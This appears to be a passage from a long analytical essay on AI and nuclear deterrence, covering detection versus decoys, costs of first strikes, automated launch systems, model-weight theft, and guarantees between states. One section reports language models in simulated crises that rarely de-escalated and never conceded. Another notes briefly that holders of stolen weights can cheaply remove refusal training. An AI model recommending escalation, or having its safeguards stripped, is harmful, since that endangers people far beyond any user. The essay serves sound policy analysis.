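Even if AI raised the chance from 95 to 99 per cent, which would be a remarkable military achievement, the attacker would still be more likely than not to suffer retaliation. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could ruin the attacker.

The chances of destroying each target may not be independent. If they all depend on one new sensor that works against either all 105 targets or none, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target is also a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all. The other 1 per cent is the chance that the rival's whole force survives and retaliates. The attacker would face a small chance of enormous retaliation instead of a large chance of small retaliation, and it could not find out beforehand whether the sensor worked against everything.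 Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials told him that an AI knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To attack, he would have to risk his country on a system that nobody had ever tried.

### Detection against deception

RAND researcher Edward Geist, who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), expects AI to help the hiding side as well as the searching side. In Lonergan's summary of his view (*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, 2025), AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, rather than give commanders a perfect picture of the enemy, and nuclear deterrence would hold. According to Winter-Levy, Geist also argues that some of the search problems may be too complex for even a very advanced AI to compute. Winter-Levy himself is not sure he would go that far.

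Deception has a numerical advantage over detection. If there are 100 launchers among 10,000 other heavy trucks, an AI that recognises 99 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other trucks for them will list 199 targets, 99 of them real. If the defender adds 900 decoys that the AI cannot tell from launchers, the list grows to 1,090. The attacker must then hit more than five times as many places, and the list still omits one real launcher.

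Some of the best countermeasures are crude. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald, who suggests covering roads with netting and building dummy vehicles. A state can also protect its submarines by playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. A state that is behind in AI can do all of this, so it does not need to match its rival's models to keep its weapons hidden.

But deception can defeat an attack without deterring it. If the decoys fool the attacker completely, it may believe it has found every launcher, strike, and then suffer retaliation that neither side wanted. To deter the attacker, the defender has to let it know that some vehicles are decoys without revealing which ones. The defender also has to guess what the attacker's sensors can detect, and a state that is far behind in AI may guess wrong. Geist's argument is therefore most persuasive when the two sides have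 fairly similar technology.

### What cheap production could change

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, worries about a wide gap in AI capabilities. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. The attacker has to meet six requirements in a single operation.

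1. It stops the rival from launching on warning, before the first warheads land.
2. It finds and destroys the rival's submarines.
3. It finds and destroys the mobile launchers.
4. It destroys the missile silos, whose positions are known but which need an almost direct hit.
5. It intercepts whatever the rival still manages to fire.
6. Its own leaders overcome their horror of using nuclear weapons.

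Pimpale expects AI to do much of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military equipment expensive, cutting its cost about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford satellites that watch the oceans and roads continuously, underwater drones that follow submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He thinks a disarming first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

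His argument depends on how much it costs one side to counter each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence cannot keep up. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence would win. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

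Even a tenfold saving would be hard to get from automating office work alone. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay for production, which takes 31 to 51 per cent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two thirds and four fifths.

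Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of bought components also includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Large savings seem plausible on equipment like that, but less likely on interceptors already made by the thousand, because their design costs are spread over many units.

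Interceptors in orbit have a further disadvantage because they circle the Earth, so only a fraction of them would be near enough to stop missiles launched from one region. If one in 20 were within reach, each extra missile the rival could launch at the same time would require 20 more interceptors. Even at $100,000 apiece, those 20 would cost $2 million, twice the price of the missile.

The attacker may also not have enough time. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Unless the lead grew, China would have equally good AI long before the system was ready. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between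 companies. A disarming strike could succeed only if the lead grows, but an expensive arms race could happen either way.

Pimpale is more persuasive about surprise attacks. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries keep most of their submarines in port. The attacker might then face only five hidden targets instead of 105. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all five. It would also have to hit everything else before the rival could launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that its leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and give an order. A rival that noticed the danger could respond fairly cheaply by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move, though this would cause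 more wear and accidents.

### How much doubt is enough

In peacetime, even a 5 per cent chance that a first strike would fail should deter nearly any leader, because striking could lose him many cities and waiting will almost certainly lose him none. Waiting may be less safe in a crisis. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute about the value of a partly successful strike. Most academics think destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons achieves little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long believed instead in damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing 20.

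Suppose a first strike leaves a 30 per cent chance of losing two cities, and a full nuclear war started by the rival would mean losing 20. The table compares striking first with waiting.

| Chance of full war if the state waits | Cities lost on average by waiting | Cities lost on average by striking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 33% | 6.7 | 0.6 |

On these numbers, the state should wait if it thinks the chance of full war is below 3 per cent. In a bad crisis it might well think the chance was higher. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at one in three or more, and at that level a strike with a 30 per cent chance of failing would seem to save about six cities. The rival can make the same calculation and would have its own reason to strike first. The table leaves out the option Kennedy took, which was to make a concession that lowers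 the chance of war. It also counts only the attacker's cities, not the people the strike would kill.

A crisis that strengthens the motive to strike also makes the strike harder, because the rival sends its launchers out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea. The attacker then faces something like 105 hidden targets again instead of five. The most dangerous moment may come early in a crisis, when leaders have begun to fear war but the rival has not yet dispersed its forces.

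Doubt also fails to deter a leader who does not feel it. If an AI's real chance of finding all of an enemy's nuclear forces is 80 per cent, but its makers have convinced him that it is 99.99 per cent, he will act on the higher figure. Players in the cyber war game made a similar mistake when they planned to attack an enemy's nuclear command network, although nobody had told them they could. But leaders have resisted such temptations before. When the United States was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept it.

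Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least confident about very rapid progress. They reason that if AI improves one state's ability to find weapons faster than the other state can adapt, the attacker may have a brief period of superiority, as the US Navy did when it could follow many Soviet submarines. A rival would notice 100,000 new interceptors in orbit but might not notice that American computers had become much better at interpreting pictures the United States already had. Even then, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect armed forces to need far longer than a few weeks to test such a system and build a war plan around it.

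### What states do when they doubt their own forces

A state that believes its nuclear forces are vulnerable can behave dangerously even if they are secure. Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second strike largely determines how much risk it will take in using AI in its nuclear forces. A confident state can keep its existing procedures, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes may use software to determine whether an attack has begun, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, or allow junior officers to launch. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to take these risks than the United States, and that Russia's interest in Poseidon is consistent with this argument.

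In 1983 an automated Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated it as a malfunction. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from, and an officer who trusted it too much might accept a false alarm. Horowitz expects this excessive trust to be worst when a technology is new and people have heard more about its promise than its faults. Later they may trust it too little, and eventually their expectations may match what it can do. But a good system could make war less likely by detecting launches sooner and giving leaders more time to think.

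Horowitz says there is too little evidence to test any of this. Perimeter fits, because the Soviet Union introduced it after years in which the United States had tracked Soviet submarines well. But Horowitz also expects authoritarian governments to automate more because they distrust their soldiers. The Soviet Union was both insecure and authoritarian, so the case cannot separate the two explanations.

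*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes measures a state might take if it feared a disarming first strike. It could give more people the authority to launch, in case AI-guided drones killed the president. It could build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Each of these measures makes retaliation more certain but also makes accidental war more likely. For example, if a state eliminated a 1 per cent annual chance of a disarming first strike by building an automatic system with a 2 per cent annual chance of firing by mistake, it would double the risk of nuclear war for both sides.

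One remedy is for governments to promise that people will always decide whether to launch. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers haven't agreed on definitions or a means of enforcing it. If Horowitz is right, the states that most need to make this promise will be the least willing to, because they feel the most vulnerable.

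### Language models in simulated crises

A person who makes the final decision may still rely on options that an AI has drawn up. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Payne could observe the opponent's reply to 268 nuclear-level moves, which were threats or more severe actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of these moves, and after 18 per cent of those at the threshold of using tactical nuclear weapons. No model made a concession, even when losing.

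These results are weak evidence on whether nuclear threats deter governments. The models had no cities to lose, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might never come again. Every game began in a crisis, so they could not be used to count the attacks that deterrence prevents from starting. It is also hard to judge whether 25 per cent is low without knowing how often people de-escalate in the same games. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

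The models' choices may not be stable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed what models decided. It also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Leaders who saw the advice change with the language would have good reason to ignore it, but in a crisis they would probably see only one version.

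### Wars that nuclear forces would not prevent

Goldstein and Salib conclude that if nuclear forces survive the arrival of much better AI, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, but they do not expect peace. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities to defend Ukraine. A state with far better AI could win such wars more easily and might start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

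Such wars could still endanger nuclear forces by accident. Horowitz notes that some command networks serve both conventional and nuclear weapons. An AI-guided attack meant to blind an enemy's air defences could also cut off its missile forces from their command. The enemy would then have only minutes to decide whether a disarming first strike had begun.

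## Whether the optimists' conclusion holds when frontier AI spreads to rivals

If a wide gap in AI between two nuclear powers is dangerous, both might be safer once the weaker one catches up. Proliferation optimists would expect this because they reason that a state with frontier AI is dangerous to attack. Once its rival has comparable models, each is dangerous for the other to attack, and both grow cautious. By this reasoning, how the rival got the models should make no difference.

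AI retaliation looks too easy to block for the optimists' conclusion to follow directly. Their argument also depends on how a weapon spreads, and AI can spread in ways that nuclear weapons could not.

| How the rival gets the model | Time it takes | Does the leader know? | Does the rival get later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own research | Months or years | Roughly | Yes, if it keeps up the research |
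| Open release, when a developer publishes the weights | Hours | Yes | Only if the developer publishes those too |
| Theft of the weights | Hours or days | Perhaps not | Only by stealing again |

### Slow spread and sudden spread

Waltz counted seven states that acquired nuclear weapons in the 35 years after 1945. He thought this slow spread was fortunate. A nuclear programme takes a skilled team years of work, so unstable governments seldom start one, and a state that finishes has experts who can look after the weapons.

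A rival that steals a model can skip those years. Copying a 700-gigabyte file, the size of DeepSeek-V3, takes about an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The thief might learn little about how the model fails. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing it, and a thief who took such a model before the tests would get the faults but not the test results. The thief could also remove the safeguards, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, as Patell and Guest note.

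A state that stole a frontier model would still need compute, and its armed forces would have to learn to use the model. That delay gives the state some of the time Waltz wanted countries to have to adjust, but the model's owner can't use it to adjust unless it has noticed the theft.

In one respect, though, sudden spread may be safer than slow spread. A nuclear programme that takes years gives rivals time to bomb it, as Israel bombed Iraq's. An AI leader that can see a rival catching up has a similar motive to attack while it is still ahead.

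If a rival steals a model's weights in an afternoon, the owner has no time for a preventive attack. By the time the owner finds out, the rival may have hidden copies in several countries. But an owner who expects a theft might attack on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

Old nuclear weapons can still deter a much stronger state. Waltz cites a 1979 estimate that China had between 120 and 160 missiles of doubtful reliability, along with 80 obsolete bombers. The Soviet Union had probably located nearly all of them. Waltz thought China's force deterred the Soviets anyway, because a few weapons might get through, and an attack on the ten largest Soviet cities would have destroyed a quarter of the country's industrial capacity. France could likewise decide how large a force it needed and, according to President Giscard d'Estaing, stay at that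 level whatever its rivals built.

A state with a stolen model can't do this, because the owner is already training the next one. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how fast the stolen one would lose its value. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capability index. If that lag continued, about four months after a theft anyone, including states that had stolen nothing, could download a model as good as the stolen one.

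The true lag could well be longer. Eight points is also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also depends on the task. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

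Meanwhile the owner's models improve. If the length of cyber tasks they can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, then after four months the owner's newest model will handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the stolen model can, and after a year nearly six times as long.

An ageing model is still dangerous to anyone who is slow to fix security flaws. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. A thief could therefore keep harming poorly defended targets long after its model had fallen behind. But it would lose the ability to harm well-defended targets much sooner, and it would need that ability to threaten a rival with ruin.

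### A theft the owner does not know about

A weapon deters an attacker only if the attacker knows, or at least suspects, that the defender has it. Suppose the owner of a model would gain 100 by attacking the state that stole it. With the stolen model, the thief has an 80 per cent chance of inflicting a loss of 300 on the owner, for an expected loss of 240. Without it, the chance would be 10 per cent and the expected loss 30.

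The owner thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that anyone has stolen its model, so it expects to lose about 40 and attacks. Because the model has been stolen, the owner's actual expected loss is 240. The theft has made the war much worse for the owner without making it any less likely. The owner would be deterred only if it put the chance of theft above one in three.

Much less suspicion is enough to deter an attack when the suspected weapon is nuclear. If the possible loss in the example were 10,000 instead of 300, a suspicion of just under 1 per cent would deter the owner. Waltz points out that Egypt could not know whether Israel had no warheads, ten or twenty. Israel could therefore deter its neighbours without admitting that it had a bomb, whereas a state with a stolen AI model would have to persuade its rival that the theft had happened.

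Persuading the owner would weaken the threat. The thief must choose, as Green and Long describe, between revealing a secret capability and keeping it useful. In the example, the owner's expected loss falls below 100 if retaliation has less than a one in three chance of succeeding. The threat still deters if the owner's repairs cut that chance from 80 to 40 per cent, but if they cut it to 20 per cent, the thief has revealed its secret without deterring the owner.

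The owner is unusually well placed to make those repairs because it has the same model. It can use the model to find weaknesses in its own networks, then fix them. It would also look for the security gap that the thief used. The thief needs that gap to steal the next model, because the stolen one will be out of date within months. A state that has stolen an AI model therefore has more reason than most to keep it secret.

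An optimist could answer that the owner should assume the worst. If stealing a model is as easy as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, a cautious government might put the chance of theft at 50 per cent. In the example, it would then expect to lose 135 and would not attack, even if nothing had been stolen. This is a fair point, but a government that suspicious would also start making repairs, and attacking would become more tempting as it made them.

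### Parity as protection for nuclear forces

In the optimists' best case, a nuclear power would use AI to protect the forces it already has. This could bring it closer to Waltz's "defensive ideal", in which defences look so strong that nobody tries to overcome them. It could use AI to find flaws in its command networks before an enemy did, and to work out what the enemy's sensors could see and which decoys would fool them. Its nuclear weapons would still provide the threat of punishment, while AI would provide deterrence by denial against a disarming first strike.

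*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* bases this argument on timing. New weapons have usually arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had had modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers, both would have been tempted to strike first. AI might produce that kind of jump by compressing decades of military research. But a leader who is unsure a first strike would succeed has to wait, and the rival can use that time to strengthen its forces, which keeps the leader unsure.

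According to the essay, buying time would probably work for China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has many more warheads but can barely compete in AI, so it could buy time but not use it. Its economy and armed forces would probably become obsolete, according to the essay, perhaps leading to a political collapse like the Soviet Union's. Smaller nuclear powers would be in even more danger.

Suppose an average of ten of a rival's weapons would survive a first strike today, and better AI lets the attacker halve that number each year. If the rival's own AI helps it double the number each year, the average stays at ten. Without that help, the average falls below one after four years.

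The essay is one writer's self-described quick thoughts, and nobody knows whether AI will help with hiding forces as much as with finding them. But a state far behind in AI would struggle to choose decoys, which fits the essay's claim that a rival needs comparable AI as well as warheads.

Theft is more useful for this purpose than for retaliation. If the thief uses a stolen model to find and fix a software hole, the hole stays closed after the model is out of date, and a good decoy may fool sensors for years. The thief can also announce that it has strengthened its command network and sent more submarines to sea without admitting the theft. It would still need newer models eventually, because the owner's next one might find holes that the stolen one had missed.

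A state that can keep up also has less reason to start a preventive war. A reader who defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney argued that stealing weights is a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Stealing weights is much less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre. For a government that fears falling behind, theft could replace an attack, and this is probably the strongest reason to think that the spread of AI could sometimes help keep the peace.

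### Agreeing to preserve the balance

Governments might reach the same result by agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two promises a leading state could make. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any major state from getting far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but bar it from threatening other states' security, for example by building defences that made their nuclear weapons useless.

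Both would rely on a proposed security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or block forbidden uses. States could use these processors to enforce a limit on the computing power used to train a model. But researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the state with the most compute could use its AI to find them faster.

The leader could instead share each new model. The rival would run it privately on its own chips, and the security processors would keep the rival from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. Sharing would avoid the main weaknesses of theft as a source of stability, because both sides would know that the rival had the model, and the rival's copy would not fall behind. But the leader would give up a great deal, and Aarne and Petrie warn that breaking into one device might be enough to extract the model.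 The technology may also take several years to develop.

Leading and lagging states would want different promises. The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which lets it keep its advantage. A lagging state that accepted one might later find that the leader had invented an unforeseen way to defeat nuclear weapons, and by then it would be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic influence.

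The leader would struggle to prove that it meant to keep either promise. Patell and Guest point out that spending money to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive state would do the same to avoid being attacked before it was ready. They think a deposit that the leader would lose if it broke its word is more promising. If domination were worth 500 to an aggressive state, spending 50 beforehand would not change its plans, but the threat of losing a deposit of 600 would. But someone would have to keep that deposit out of the hands of a state that had just become overwhelmingly powerful.

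### Why equals may still fight

Neither side can tell from rough equality who would win. Waltz notes that in 1914 Germany and France each believed their forces were quite evenly matched, yet each hoped to win. Montgomery (2019) observes that military strength is often hard to judge before a war, which gives states a reason to demonstrate it from time to time. A thief, however, cannot easily demonstrate a stolen model without revealing the theft.

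Hidden improvements matter most when two sides are nearly equal. Suppose war between two states becomes possible only when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 per cent. Each state has a secret improvement that doubles its odds of winning, and neither knows about the other's.

| Balance that both can see | First state's estimate of its own chance | Second state's estimate of its own chance | Total |
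|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 67% | 67% | 133% |
| 90–10 | 95% | 18% | 113% |

The equal states may fight if each is confident of winning, while the unequal ones still have a deal that both prefer. The secret theft of a model could make both sides confident. The owner believes it is well ahead, and the thief, which has studied the model, believes it knows how to beat it.

This reply is weaker where nuclear weapons are involved, because even a state optimistic about winning would expect nuclear retaliation to do more harm than victory was worth. Equality in AI is therefore safest when it keeps both sides' nuclear forces secure. It is much less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, or in disputes that nobody would risk nuclear war over.

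### How much a small lead is worth

Most of these conclusions depend on what a state can do with a lead of about four months.

| Question | If the lead is worth little | If the lead is worth a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stolen model stay useful? | Yes, for some time | Only briefly |
| Can a rival that is slightly behind protect its nuclear forces? | Probably | Perhaps not |
| Does one theft remove the fear of falling behind? | Largely, though there was little to fear | Only until the owner's next model |
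| Is the leader tempted to attack before its rival catches up? | Hardly | Possibly |
| Does a theft deter an owner who doesn't suspect it? | No | No |

Events up to 2026 fit the middle column better, since the American lead has not visibly given the United States a way to disarm China. The right-hand column could apply if AI takes over AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, a model stolen four months earlier would be more than three years behind at today's pace. A rival would then need continuous access to the leader's newest models, or an equally fast research programme, to keep up.

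The value of a lead also depends on what its holder is willing to lose. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in a reply to a reader, that a government that cares about its citizens would need to be almost certain of winning with almost no losses before it attacked a nuclear power. A government that cared less about them could act on a much smaller lead. The author worries that automation could make governments care less, because a state whose factories and armies ran without people would depend less on keeping its citizens alive.
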